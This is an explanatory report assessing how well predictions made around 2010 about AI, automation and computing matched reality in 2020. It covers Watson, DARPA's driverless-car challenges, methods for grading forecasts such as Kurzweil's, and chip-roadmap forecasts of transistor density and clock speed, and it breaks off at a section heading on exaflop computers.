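# How well did predictions made around 2010 foresee AI, automation and computing in 2020?

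## What could computers do when these predictions were made?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the part of computer science concerned with getting machines to do things that take intelligence when people do them, such as playing chess or transcribing a phone call. Researchers usually date the field from a 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth College, and people have been making forecasts about it since then. Between 2008 and 2012, researchers, companies, government agencies, professional futurists and amateurs on the internet published new predictions of what computers and robots would be doing by about 2020. Their expectations depended a good deal on what the machines of the time could do.

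Much of the AI in use in 2010 was no longer called AI. The futurist David Wood (2010), in *Progress with AI*, listed machine translation, speech recognition, logistics, medical diagnosis and Google's search engine among AI's commercial successes, and quoted the philosopher Nick Bostrom's remark that people stop calling a thing AI once it becomes useful and common. Each of these was "narrow" AI, a system for one kind of job. Human-level AI means a machine that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. For example, a single system could prepare a company's accounts, then learn contract law and draft its contracts. Nobody had anything close to this in 2010.

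The best-known measure of such a machine was the Turing test, in which a judge must tell a machine from a person by conversation alone. Alan Turing, the British mathematician who proposed it in 1950, expected that in about fifty years a machine would fool an average judge at least 30% of the time after five minutes of questions. Sixty years after that prediction, Wood thought computers were still far from conversing with the richness and common sense of a person.

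### What the public used

The iPhone went on sale in 2007 and the first Android phone in 2008, so the smartphone was new. In May 2011, 35% of American adults owned one, while 83% had a mobile phone of some kind, according to Pew Research Center's *Smartphone Adoption and Usage*. About one in five adults in the poorest households owned a smartphone, compared with roughly three quarters in the richest.

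To search the web, people typed a few keywords and looked for the answer in the pages that came back. In *Q&A* (Greene, 2007), Peter Norvig, then Google's director of research, described the product as a box and a list of ten results, a format Google had stuck with. He saw no big advance in letting people type full questions, since "What is the capital of France?" would bring up nothing better than "capital of France". Google's language work focused on words and phrases, such as recognizing that "Vegas" means "Las Vegas" but "York" does not mean "New York". Free translation websites were similarly limited and could give a reader the gist of a foreign news story, often in garbled sentences.

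Speech recognition made many mistakes when people talked naturally. Engineers measure these mistakes by word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words as a share of the words actually spoken. *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks*, a 2011 Microsoft paper, reported a rate of 27.4% for the established method on one standard set of recorded phone calls. In *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016) measured professional transcribers at 5.9% on similar calls between strangers. The recordings differed, so the comparison is approximate, but the gap was plainly wide. Dictation by one careful speaker into a good microphone was much easier to recognize.

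Robots were common in factories and rare elsewhere. Industrial arms had welded and painted car bodies for decades, repeating movements that an engineer had programmed, usually behind a safety fence. Few could adjust if a part was in the wrong place. The only home robots that sold in large numbers were vacuum cleaners.

### What laboratories could show

Demonstrations were much more advanced than products, and two of them shaped what people expected. The first was of driverless cars. DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, held a race for driverless vehicles across 142 miles of desert in March 2004. None of the 15 starters finished, and the best covered 7.5 miles. Eighteen months later, five vehicles completed a 132-mile desert course, and Stanford University's entry won in just under seven hours (DARPA, 2014).

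The third event, the Urban Challenge of November 2007, took place on the roads of a closed air base in California. Eleven finalists had to merge, park and take their turn at junctions among thirty cars with professional drivers. DARPA gave the teams a digital map of the course two days ahead, but the list of checkpoints only five minutes before the start. Six vehicles finished. The cars from Cornell and MIT bumped sides at low speed while trying to share a lane, and officials separated them and let both carry on. Carnegie Mellon University's car won on points, although DARPA's accounts differ on whether it or Stanford's crossed the line first.

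Self-driving cars progressed quickly, from 7.5 miles of desert to a mock city in under four years, but the mock city was a closed course with a detailed map, no pedestrians and an official ready to stop any car by remote control. In October 2010 Google revealed that its cars had driven more than 140,000 miles on public roads in California. *Would you let Google drive you to work?* (Weintraub, 2010) reported that the company turned the system off only for unusual events, such as a cyclist running a red light, and that most experts thought autonomous vehicles were at least eight years from the streets.

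The second demonstration was Watson, a computer that IBM built to play the American television quiz *Jeopardy!*. The quiz is a good test of language because the clues cover almost any subject, often with puns, and a wrong answer costs money. IBM's respected earlier question-answering program got 13% of a sample of *Jeopardy!* clues right. After about three years of work by some 20 researchers, Watson answered 70% of clues and got about 85% of those right (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010, *Building Watson*).

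Watson first analysed the clue's grammar and worked out what type of answer it needed. It then searched a stored library of encyclopedias, news stories and other texts for several hundred candidate answers, and a quick filter cut these to about 100. Watson looked for passages supporting each remaining candidate, and more than 50 separate programs scored that evidence. For the clue "He was presidentially pardoned on September 8, 1974", one retrieved passage was "Ford pardoned Nixon on Sept. 8, 1974". Programs that counted matching words gave Ford and Nixon nearly the same score, since both names appear in the sentence, but a program that compared who did what to whom favoured Nixon. A final stage, which IBM had tuned on old clues with known answers, combined all the scores into one confidence figure, and Watson pressed the buzzer only if that figure was high enough.

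IBM's Watson took two hours to process a *Jeopardy!* clue on a single processor. IBM cut the time to a few seconds by spreading the work over thousands of processors. The version televised in February 2011 filled ten racks, held 2,880 processor cores and had no internet connection, according to IBM's *Watson, ‘Jeopardy!’ champion*. Watson finished with $77,147, against $24,000 for Ken Jennings, who had won 74 games in a row, and $21,600 for Brad Rutter.

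Watson's score in the *Jeopardy!* match somewhat overstated its ability to answer questions. Markoff (2011), in *Computer Wins on 'Jeopardy!'*, noted that Watson could press the buzzer within ten milliseconds when its confidence was high, and that it buzzed first on 24 of 30 clues in one round. IBM and the producers had also agreed to leave out clues with pictures or sound. Watson still made errors, such as answering "Toronto" to a clue in the category "U.S. Cities". The pre-match tests on unseen clues are better evidence than the match, and they show a real advance in answering questions. But the system was specialised. When Ferrucci and colleagues ran it on a different set of factual questions in 2010, it got 51% right, and 67% after they had adapted it.

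### Rules, databases, statistics and neural networks

Watson combined more than 100 techniques because no single one was good enough, and together they covered most of the ways people built AI at the time.

The oldest approach was to write the rules by hand. An expert system is a program that stores a specialist's knowledge as a long list of if-then rules. Muehlhauser (2016), in a study of past AI forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, cites R1, which helped the Digital Equipment Corporation configure customers' orders and by 1986 was saving it an estimated $40 million a year. Such systems worked where the subject was small and stable, because people had to write and maintain every rule.

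Computers could also look up information that people had stored in a structured form, such as the fact that Georgia borders Florida to the north. Matching an ordinary English question to the right entry was difficult. Watson had large databases of such facts, but it could look up the answer directly for fewer than 2% of clues.

In machine learning, engineers fit software to examples instead of writing its rules by hand. To get a program that recognises pictures of cats, they collect thousands of pictures labelled "cat" or "not cat" and adjust the program until it gives the same labels. By 2010 this was the standard approach in speech, translation and search, mostly in the form of statistical models. A translation program used millions of sentences that people had already translated to estimate which French phrase most likely corresponded to an English one. These programs could not use raw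 data well, so specialists still had to decide first which features of a sound or image mattered and write code to extract them.

A neural network is a kind of machine-learning program made up of layers of simple units. Each unit adds up the numbers it receives, giving some more weight than others, and passes on a result. During training, the computer compares the network's output with the correct answer, works out whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the error, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Repeating this over many examples can produce a program that reads handwritten digits on cheques, for example.

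Deep learning is machine learning with neural networks of many layers. It is appealing because the network finds the useful features itself. In an image, the first layer typically comes to detect edges, the next small arrangements of edges, and later ones parts of objects. The speech recognition in Android phones from 2012 is an early example of deep learning. A large language model is a very large neural network that, once trained to predict text, can answer questions, write and program. OpenAI's GPT-3, the model family behind the first ChatGPT, dates from 2020, and no forecaster in 2010 had seen anything like it.

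Few researchers in 2008 expected neural networks to succeed. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015), three of those who did, recall that most of the machine-learning community had largely abandoned them by the late 1990s. Researchers commonly believed that training would get stuck on a mediocre set of weights, and they were also short of data and computing power. Interest revived around 2006, when a small group backed by a Canadian research institute found a way to train the layers one at a time. Speech recognition was the first area to benefit. The Microsoft paper of 2011 reported that a deep network cut the error rate on those recorded phone calls from 27.4% to 18.5%, an unusually large gain for a single step on an established test.

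*Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy" (Nature 521 p 436)* disputes the view that neural networks were neglected, noting that they won a traffic sign recognition contest in 2011 with half the error rate of the human participants. This is a fair correction about what specialists could have known by then. It is weaker evidence that forecasters outside the field were paying attention, and most of the 2008–2012 predictions came before these results or within months of them.

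### Moore's law

Nearly every forecaster relied on Moore's law. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed that the number of transistors on a chip was doubling at a regular pace, which he later put at about every two years. Transistors are the tiny switches that do a chip's work, so more of them generally meant more computing for the same money. At that pace the number grows 32-fold in ten years, so a forecaster in 2010 could predict remarkable machines for 2020 without naming any new invention.

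Forecasters already disagreed about whether the trend would last. Wood's post quotes the market research firm iSuppli, which predicted in 2009 that the price of chip-making equipment would end Moore's law as a commercial force after 2014. An analyst at a rival firm replied that many people had predicted its end and all had been wrong. Wood expected Moore's law to last at least another five years.

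Computers had become more capable through better algorithms as well as faster chips. Wood repeats a calculation by Geordie Rose of the computer company D-Wave that a 2007 supercomputer would need ten years to factor a 75-digit number using the best method of 1977, while a 1977 home computer would need only three using the method of 2007. Neural networks also gained more from hardware than Moore's law alone would suggest, because their arithmetic resembles that of video-game graphics. Microsoft's *Speech Recognition Leaps Forward* reports that a graphics card could carry out almost 500 such computations at once, and according to LeCun and colleagues, graphics cards made training 10 to 20 times faster.

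### Who made the predictions

The forecasters fall into five groups, and they had different reasons for publishing.

Academic researchers needed funding, and a grant proposal is partly a prediction. The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop suggested that ten people could make a significant advance in one summer. But in a 1973 report to the British government, the mathematician James Lighthill condemned AI for missing its "grandiose objectives", and funding cuts followed. Muehlhauser found that after about 1973 few experts talked about human-level AI as a medium-term prospect. Academics in 2010 therefore had reason to sound optimistic about their next project but cautious about the distant future.

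Firms had products to sell. Ferrucci and colleagues write that IBM wanted a challenge with the public appeal of its chess computer Deep Blue and "clear relevance to IBM business interests". When Watson's victory aired, IBM was preparing to announce an assistant for doctors, and a voice-operated version might be available in as little as 18 months. Market analysis firms such as iSuppli sell the forecasts themselves.

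Government bodies published forecasts and targets because they had to plan budgets, equipment and regulation years ahead. DARPA wanted vehicles that could one day replace soldiers in supply convoys, and a race with a cash prize was a way to find out how far off they were. Many of these official statements set a goal for a programme without predicting that anyone would reach it.

Futurists write and speak about the future for a living or as a serious sideline, and vivid predictions with specific dates do well in books and talks. Their predictions differed, however. Early in 2010, Wood was one of 37 people who each named five trends they expected to change mobile technology over the next decade. According to Wood, nobody else on the list mentioned AI or the personal digital assistant.

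Open forecasting communities are mostly online groups where anyone can post a prediction or put a probability on someone else's. On Long Bets, for example, people stake money on a dated claim and the winnings go to charity. People take part mainly out of curiosity, and also for the pleasure of having been right in public. These communities also gathered forecasts from people who might not have published any. In 2011 and 2012, Alexander Kruel, a member of the discussion site LessWrong, interviewed researchers about when human-level AI might arrive. By Muehlhauser's count, Kruel's interviewees are one of just three groups that together made about 70% of the individual forecasts in one widely used collection. The other two are the first generation of AI scientists and a close-knit circle of futurists from the 1990s.

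## How can a ten-year prediction be scored fairly?

Forecasters rarely write predictions that a grader can simply mark right or wrong. A paragraph about life in 2020 may hold half a dozen claims, one of them already true and another too vague to check, and the grader has to decide what to do with each. Those decisions can greatly affect the score. Different graders have judged 86%, 42% and 30% of the American inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 to be right. Fixing the grading rules before looking up the outcomes makes it harder to bend them to suit a particular forecaster.

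### Which predictions count

A 2020 forecast is a prediction published from 2008 to 2012 with a deadline from 2018 to 2022. Only these forecasts count toward the tally of hits and misses. A comparison forecast is a prediction from outside those dates that helps in judging the others. Kurzweil's best-known predictions are comparison forecasts because he wrote them in the 1990s.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks drew up a list of predictions on January 1, 2018. In *Predictions Scorecard*, he gave events a "by" date, a "no earlier than" date or both, and used a separate label for anything he did not expect before 2050. He colours in each prediction once events have settled it. The format is worth copying because it tests sceptical predictions too. For example, "no earlier than 2019" fails if the event happens in 2018.

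A goal is a target that a programme or company sets for itself, not a forecast of what will happen. A missed goal may mean only that the funding ran out, or that the target was set high to attract funding. This report gives goals a verdict, as it does forecasts, but labels them as goals because they are weaker evidence of foresight.

### Splitting a paragraph into claims

A prediction should be split into separate claims wherever one part could come true without the other. In his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, Kurzweil predicted that personal computers in 2009 would come in many sizes and shapes, and would commonly be part of clothing and jewelry. The first claim was plainly true by 2009, but the second was doubtful.

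Even with a rule like this, people split the same text differently. In January 2010 Kurzweil counted 108 predictions for 2009 in his book, and by October he counted 147. Stuart Armstrong, an Oxford researcher who organised an independent assessment, divided the same material into 172 statements. *Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong, 2013) drew complaints from readers about the effects of splitting. One volunteer grader pointed to a passage predicting that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel while local roads stayed mostly conventional. The grader had marked the first statement false and the second true, so Kurzweil got one out of two for correctly predicting only that most roads would stay the same.

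Claims that depend on each other cause the opposite problem. If three statements all assume a fourth, and the fourth is wrong, a grader records four misses for one mistake. Another reader observed that anyone could make a thousand predictions about computer speed in a few minutes, and nearly all would succeed or fail together. So dependent claims count once, and a remark that something will stay the same does not count as a separate hit.

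### Six verdicts and two dates

Each claim gets one of six verdicts. Apart from one invented case, the examples are comparison forecasts or come from LessWrong.

| Verdict | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | True by the deadline | Kurzweil, for 2009: people mainly use portable computers. Laptops began to outsell desktops worldwide in 2008. |
| Partly correct | The thing arrived, but less widely or less capably than the claim said | Kurzweil, for 2009: people commonly use telephones that translate speech. The first apps came out that year. |
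| Late | Untrue at the deadline, true by December 2026 | Kurzweil, for 2009: a supercomputer performs 20 quadrillion operations per second. IBM's Sequoia did so in 2012. |
| Wrong | Still untrue in December 2026 | Kurzweil, for 2019: phone calls routinely include three-dimensional images projected into the eyes. |
| Too cautious | The event came well before the forecast date | Invented case: a device reaches half of homes in 2014, and the forecast said 2020. |
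| Unscorable | Reasonable graders cannot agree on what would settle it | A LessWrong user, for the 2010s: films cross the "uncanny valley". |

A forecast is correct if it came true by its own deadline, late if it came true after that but by December 2026, and wrong otherwise. A simple right-or-wrong score would treat a forecaster who predicted an invention that arrived four years late the same as one who predicted something that never arrived, although the first did better. The share of late verdicts depends partly on when the grading is done, because the longer a grader waits, the more wrong forecasts become late ones.

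Kurzweil had predicted that by 2019 most teaching and most meetings would take place at a distance. Both predictions were false in 2019 but true for a while in 2020, because the COVID-19 pandemic had closed schools and offices. Armstrong recruited volunteers to grade the 2019 predictions and, in *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019* (2020), instructed them to ignore the pandemic. One reader agreed that the sudden change did not count as a success for Kurzweil, who had described a normal state of affairs, not a temporary emergency response. For the same reason, any 2020 forecast about something the pandemic pushed sharply up or down, such as office work or air travel, is more fairly scored against the 2019 figure.

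### Quantities, and the forecast that nothing changes

For forecasts that give a number, the error factor is the larger of the predicted and actual quantities divided by the smaller, with a note of which was larger. A factor of 1 means the forecast was exactly right. A ratio suits computing better than a difference because computing quantities tend to grow by multiples, so predicting 10 when the answer is 20 is as large a mistake as predicting 1,000 when the answer is 2,000.

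When a quantity grows as fast as supercomputer speed, a large error in the number can be a small error in the date, so it helps to give both. In his 2010 review of his own predictions, Kurzweil noted that the machine IBM was building would be nearly eight times as fast as the fastest computer then running. So a year after the deadline, his supercomputer prediction was still too high by a factor of almost 8. A critic had called it laughably wrong, and Kurzweil replied that it was off by a few years.

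A forecast should also do better than the no-change baseline, the forecast that things stay as they are. In February 2005 Kurzweil told the TED conference that by 2010 computers would disappear into clothing and surroundings, with images written directly onto the retina. Taken literally, the prediction failed. In *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (IEEE Spectrum, 2010), the science journalist John Rennie considered a looser reading, in which phones and tablets take over jobs that only computers used to do. On that reading the prediction came true, but it was already true in 2005, because Treo and BlackBerry smartphones had been on sale since 2002.

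A perfect record should also be compared with the baseline, because safe predictions can produce one. In *Futurist predictions*, the programmer Dan Luu graded a range of forecasters and gave the economist Bryan Caplan 100%. Caplan mostly took the other side of people's bad bets and made very conservative predictions. That takes skill, since others were willing to bet against him, but it would not have told anyone in 2010 what was about to be invented.

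### How much the grader matters

Kurzweil's predictions rest on his "law of accelerating returns", the claim that information technology's total capacity and its capacity per dollar both grow exponentially. His 1999 book described life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) graded all 147 of its predictions for 2009. He rated 115 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct" (true by 2010 or 2011), 17 partly correct and 3 wrong. His figure of 86% correct combines the first two groups.

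Many of the grades depend on generous readings of ordinary words. His evidence that computers were commonly part of clothing included music players clipped to sleeves and a jacket with up to 24 hidden pockets for gadgets. He rated the claim that people typically have at least a dozen networked computers on or around them "essentially correct", partly because he counted a chip with several processing cores as several computers. He also held that three-dimensional chips were in common use. Rennie replied in IEEE Spectrum that they were a niche product, and cited a 2008 market survey that expected them to have only about 6% of the non-memory chip market by 2015.

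Kurzweil could also be strict in scoring his own predictions. In a reply to a critic at Forbes, reprinted in 33rd Square's *Ray Kurzweil Defends His Predictions* (2012), he still counted his prediction about self-driving cars as wrong. Google's cars had by then driven more than 200,000 miles in traffic, but he considered the technology experimental.

Armstrong wanted graders with no stake in the answer, so he asked for volunteers on LessWrong and on a Reddit forum about the future. Eighteen people signed up and nine graded statements. A companion post to *Assessing Kurzweil* describes the procedure. Each volunteer received the 172 statements in a different random order and graded as many as they liked, from 10 to all 172, on a five-point scale: true, weakly true, cannot decide, weakly false, false. They produced 531 grades, or about three per statement. Their instructions were to judge each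 statement on its own, not to mark down trivial ones, and not to give Kurzweil the benefit of the doubt over ambiguous wording. The test was whether a reader in 1999 who believed the prediction could have gained something from it.

A second group did the same task through Youtopia, a website where volunteers earn points for good works, and could choose which statements to grade. In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise for 105 statements about 2019. Thirty-four people sent back 3,078 grades, and 24 of them graded every statement.

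| Graders | Year predicted | Statements | True or weakly true | Could not decide | False or weakly false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil himself | 2009 | 147 | 86% | (12% "partly correct") | 2% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 42% | 12% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 2009 | 171 | 30% | 13% | 57% |
| Armstrong's 34 volunteers | 2019 | 105 | about 24% | about 10% | about 65% |

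Just over half of the grades for Kurzweil's 2019 predictions were "false", the lowest on the scale. He unsurprisingly did worse over twenty years than over ten, but the drop was strikingly large.

Most of the gap between Kurzweil's and Armstrong's assessments of the 2009 predictions must come from how each side read the words and what each side believed about the world. Extra time does not explain it, because Armstrong gave Kurzweil the same two years of grace he gave himself and told graders to count anything true by 2011. Counting every "cannot decide" as a hit would not close the gap either, since it would raise the nine volunteers' figure only to 54%.

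Kurzweil reasonably complained that most of his critics picked a few failures and ignored the rest. A blogger had questioned seven predictions and the Forbes writer discussed twelve. The complaint doesn't apply to Armstrong, whose volunteers covered the whole list. Kurzweil also argued that his predictions named decades, not exact years, and that his opponents expected his inventions to take centuries, if they came at all. He has a $20,000 bet with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029. If one passes in 2033, he said, Kapor will win the money, but Kurzweil's picture of the future will have been "essentially correct". He wants credit for the direction as well as the date. That is fair, but the verdict "late" already gives that credit, so it is not a reason to call the forecast correct.

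The volunteers could be wrong too. Readers of *Assessing Kurzweil* pointed out that people often don't know how far the newest technology has spread, and that a vague claim will look false to an uncharitable grader. One reader suggested showing the graders Kurzweil's evidence and seeing how many changed their minds, which would be a good test. The 2020 graders also disagreed with one another. On a scale from 1 to 5, the standard deviation of their ratings averaged 0.97, compared with 2 for an even split between the extremes. They agreed completely on only five statements, all of them false and all about virtual reality or simulated presence. They disagreed most about whether computing was so widespread that a student without a computer was rarely at a disadvantage.

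Luu's figure for Kurzweil is lower still, at 7%. Luu graded the Wikipedia list that an admiring article had cited in support of the 86% claim, using the version online when the article appeared. That list differs from Kurzweil's set of 147 predictions, so 7% and 86% are not directly comparable. Still, the range is wide enough that a forecaster's percentage means little unless the reader knows who graded the predictions and by what rules.

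The sensible way to score the 2020 forecasts is to follow Armstrong's instructions closely. A claim means what an ordinary reader would have understood when it was published, and the forecaster gets no benefit from ambiguity. "Common" refers to how many people use a thing, so finding one on sale is not enough.

### Scoring a probability

Some forecasters state how sure they are, and the Brier score takes this into account, while a verdict of right or wrong does not. The score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Zero is a perfect score and 1 is the worst possible. A forecast of 50% always scores 0.25.

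LessWrong's *New Year's Predictions Thread*, which opened at the end of 2009, invited predictions about the next year and the next decade, with probabilities where practical. One user was 99% confident that nobody would develop human-level AI within ten years. Nobody did, so the prediction's Brier score, where lower is better, is (0.99 − 1)², or 0.0001. Another user gave a 75% chance that brain-computer interfaces would reach consumer devices by 2020, letting someone find the nearest McDonald's with a thought, for instance. The user later ruled this prediction wrong, so its score is (0.75 − 0)², or 0.5625. The score depends on the outcome at the deadline, so it would stay the same even if such devices became common afterwards.

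The two forecasts average 0.2813, slightly worse than saying 50% both times, because one confident miss outweighed an almost perfect forecast. Squaring is meant to penalize large errors much more than small ones, and it gives forecasters a reason to be honest. Suppose an event has a 75% chance and the forecaster knows it. Saying 75% will score 0.1875 on average, while rounding up to 100% to sound decisive will average 0.25, the same as always saying 50%.

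A single Brier score is still weak evidence of a forecaster's skill. On human-level AI, another user put the chance of success within the decade at about 15%, and reported that the AI researcher Shane Legg had said 10%. Their scores are 0.0225 and 0.01. The user who was 99% confident that it would not arrive did better than both, but by so little that the result hardly shows who understood the subject. If it had arrived, that user would have scored 0.9801, against 0.81 for Legg. It takes many forecasts to tell a well-informed person from a bold one. A no-change baseline, which gives no chance to either human-level AI or consumer brain interfaces, would have scored a perfect zero on both.

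### A forecast that nobody can score

The same thread has a forecast that is imprecise even though it gives a probability, a deadline and a clear subject. One user was 90% confident that films would cross the "uncanny valley" by the end of the decade. The uncanny valley is the unease people feel at an artificial human who looks almost real. The user gave separate, much lower odds for humanoid robots and video game characters.

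The forecast didn't specify how to tell whether it had come true. Within a few comments, one reader asked why *Avatar* didn't already count, and another thought *The Curious Case of Benjamin Button* had managed it the year before. When somebody asked how to check, the forecaster proposed an ordinary screening at which the audience fails to notice that a lead actor is synthetic. That would have been a good test, but it was an ideal rather than a condition of the forecast.

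Later films left it unclear whether computer-generated faces had crossed the uncanny valley. In 2015 a computer-generated face stood in for the late actor Paul Walker in some shots, and audiences were unsure which ones were real. *Rogue One* recreated two characters from the original *Star Wars*, which some viewers found convincing and others found creepy. The Brier score is 0.01 if the valley was crossed and 0.81 if it wasn't. There is no honest way to choose between these scores, so the prediction is unscorable.

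Two users in the same thread easily avoided this problem by agreeing on the terms of a bet. One had given a 50% chance to a "major terrorist attack" in the United States in 2010, and the other, Paul Crowley, offered to bet $50 against it. They defined the attack as a deliberate one with a political aim that killed at least ten people on American soil or on a flight to or from the country, and agreed that a vote of LessWrong users would settle any dispute. Crowley won and collected his money. Other users were vaguer. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist who founded LessWrong, predicted only "collaborative filtering", meaning software that recommends things by comparing people's tastes, and added that in 2020 people would say he had called it. One reader answered that they were more likely to call it too vague. In *New Year's Prediction Thread (2012)*, the organiser asked people to be fairly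 specific so that their predictions would not be too hard to judge.

### Why remembered predictions mislead

Whether people remember a prediction depends a lot on how it turned out. They repeat spectacular hits for decades and put spectacular misses in lists of things experts got wrong, but they forget dull forecasts that proved about right. A sample collected from memory, or from articles about famous predictions, therefore contains too many of both extremes.

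Luu found that poor forecasters tend to pick a few predictions that were accurate, or sounded close to accurate, and use them to promote their next ones. Admirers also choose favorable examples. Rennie notes that praise for Kurzweil often begins with his 1990 prediction of portable computers linked to international networks of information. In 1987, the French were already using almost three million terminals to look up phone numbers and chat with strangers on the state's Minitel service.

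A fair method is to choose the predictions before checking the results, then grade all of them. Armstrong did this by taking every statement about 2009 in one book. The LessWrong thread is also useful because it still contains both its successes and the failures that a book of a futurist's best predictions would leave out. When users revisited it about ten years later, one judged most of the predictions quite wrong and noted that others had called them overconfident at the time. James Miller had given a 75% chance that genetic selection or modification would have been used to raise the expected intelligence of at least 10,000 babies in China. He later wrote of this prediction, "I was very, very wrong."

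Luu started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, to avoid choosing people by how well they had done, and found that they all had poor records. Luu had to rely on memory to find better forecasters for comparison, and warned that this could bias the result. Wikipedia's list is also biased, since an accurate forecaster with nothing exciting to say is unlikely to become a well-known futurist.

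Selection bias affects every collection of forecasts from around 2010 to some degree. A search finds only forecasts that somebody archived, quoted or argued about, and bold claims attract more of this attention than cautious ones. The success rate of such a collection is therefore a poor estimate of how well everybody was predicting at the time. Comparisons within a complete list, such as a survey in which every answer survives, are more trustworthy.

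## Did computing power, data and connected devices grow as forecast?

The hard part of grading a numerical forecast is finding an outcome measured the same way. Chip makers changed what they meant by "5 nanometres", a clock speed can be a peak or an everyday figure, and the firms that counted the world's data and devices changed their definitions.

A numerical forecast counts as correct here if it was off by a factor of no more than 1.25, and as partly correct if it was off by a factor of up to 2. If the error was larger, the forecast counts as too cautious when the real figure was higher than predicted, and as late or wrong when it was lower.

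### The chip industry's roadmap

The best-informed forecasts came from the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS), which chip makers, their suppliers and researchers from Europe, Japan, Korea, Taiwan and the United States wrote together. Working groups revised it every year and looked 15 years ahead. They started from Moore's law and worked out what the industry would have to invent to keep pace with it.

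That makes the roadmap hard to score. Its tables used red for numbers that nobody yet knew how to achieve in manufacturing. ITRS's *Executive Summary* (2009) calls it "a serious mistake" to assume that every number is on its way to production, and describes the whole roadmap as "not so much a forecasting exercise" as a guide to research. It also concedes that the roadmap was partly self-fulfilling, because companies measured themselves against it. Treating its feature sizes as plain predictions would be unfair, so they count here as goals.

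The main measure of feature size was half-pitch, which is half the distance (the pitch) from one parallel wire on a chip to the next. A smaller half-pitch means a denser chip. The 2009 edition gave a half-pitch of 54 nanometres (nm, billionths of a metre) for a processor's first wiring layer that year and forecast 11.9 nm for 2020. IRDS's *Executive Summary* (2020), from the roadmap's successor, gives a minimum pitch of 36 nm for the new logic chips of 2020, which is a half-pitch of 18 nm. The actual figure was therefore larger than forecast, by an error factor of 18 ÷ 11.9, or about 1.5. Because the 2020 figure is for the tightest layer on the chip, which may not be the first, the error for the first layer was at least this large.

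Chip makers sold these chips as "5 nm". According to EDACafe (2020), this practice dates from the 1990s, when marketing departments wanted more impressive numbers and the names began to diverge from the measured half-pitch. Anyone who read the label as a measurement would wrongly conclude that the industry had beaten its roadmap by a factor of more than two.

Wires on chips shrank more slowly than the 2009 roadmap planned, but transistor counts kept up. The roadmap projected that the number of transistors on a processor would double every two years until 2013 and every three years after that, or rise about fivefold from 2013 to 2020. Apple's phone processors went from about 1 billion transistors in 2013 to 11.8 billion in 2020, on a slightly smaller chip. Intel, the leader in 2009, slowed down roughly as projected, but the roadmap's forecasts were for the first manufacturer to reach each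 step, which by 2020 was Taiwan's TSMC. Design changes made up for the slower shrinking of wires. Transistors that stand up from the chip's surface went into production in 2011, four years ahead of the roadmap, and engineers found ways to fit each circuit into less space.

### Clock speed

A processor works in time with a clock, which ticks three billion times a second in a 3-gigahertz (GHz) chip. Until about 2000, editions of the roadmap projected that clock speed would double with each generation of chips. ITRS's *System Drivers* (2009) splits that doubling into two factors of about 1.4, one from faster transistors and the other from dividing the work into smaller steps so that less had to happen per tick. Designers could not keep dividing the work, because a clock pulse needs a minimum length and each extra step adds its own delay. Heat also limited clock speed. By 2007 high-end processors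 had settled at about 120 watts, the most heat an affordable package could remove.

The committees took years to scale back their forecasts for clock speeds. The 2001 edition forecast 6.7 GHz by 2007, according to a table reproduced in Kahng (2002). The 2005 edition assumed growth of 18% a year, the 2007 edition 8% and the 2011 edition 4%. ITRS's *Executive Summary* (2011) gives a 2020 forecast of 5.329 GHz, alongside the 12.361 GHz implied by the trend used in 2009 and 2010.

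Scoring the older forecast takes three steps.

1. Settle what the number meant. The roadmap was forecasting the maximum clock speed on the chip.
2. Find a matching outcome. IRDS's *More Moore* (2020) gives 3.1 GHz for 2020, but at the normal supply voltage, which is not a maximum. Intel's fastest desktop processor of 2020 peaked at 5.3 GHz, which is the better match.
3. Divide the larger by the smaller: 12.361 ÷ 5.3 = 2.33, with the predicted figure larger.

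Using the everyday speed of 3.1 GHz would have given an error factor of 4, so the choice of comparison speed matters a lot. The 2011 forecast of 5.329 GHz was almost exactly right against the peak speed but 1.7 times too high against the everyday speed. The peak comparison is fairer, partly because the 2011 trend started from 3.6 GHz in 2010, which was also the peak speed of Intel's flagship desktop chip that year.

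### More processors instead of faster ones

The solution was to do more work in parallel. The power a chip spends on switching is roughly C × V² × f, where C is the electrical capacitance it has to charge, V the voltage and f the clock speed. If one processor core is replaced with two, each running at half the speed and half the voltage, the pair can do the same amount of work using 2 × C × (V/2)² × (f/2), a quarter of the original power. This calculation is idealised, because voltage cannot fall that far in practice and the software has to divide its work neatly between the cores.

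The 2009 roadmap argued that making single cores more sophisticated was a poor use of transistors, because a new processor design typically took two to three times the area of the old one and ran only 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast. It predicted that general-purpose cores would share the chip with "helper engines" for graphics, encryption and signal processing, because hardware built for one task could be up to ten thousand times more energy-efficient than a general-purpose processor. It assumed that phone-type chips would have 8 to 12 main processors by 2020, and the best Android phones that year had eight.

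This was a good forecast of the shift in hardware. Graphics processors (GPUs), which already had many simple arithmetic units carrying out the same instruction on different numbers, became the main hardware for heavy computing. Nvidia's A100, a 2020 data-centre chip descended from its graphics cards, ran at about 1.4 GHz, a quarter of the peak clock speed of the fastest desktop processor, but did far more arithmetic. AI accelerators such as Google's Tensor Processing Unit, in use since 2015, went further and left out most of the circuitry not needed for multiplying large grids of numbers. A chart in the 2020 roadmap shows GPU-accelerated computing bringing performance back to its historical trend and then above it.

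The 2009 edition of the roadmap listed networking, games, multimedia and security as uses for parallel chips, but it did not foresee the part GPUs would play in AI. It also predicted that the chip in a high-end game machine would need more than 70 trillion operations a second by 2022, but the consoles on sale that year managed 10 to 12 trillion. Nvidia's largest graphics card did pass 70 trillion in 2022, but its chip was nearly three times the size the roadmap assumed.

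### The exaflop computer

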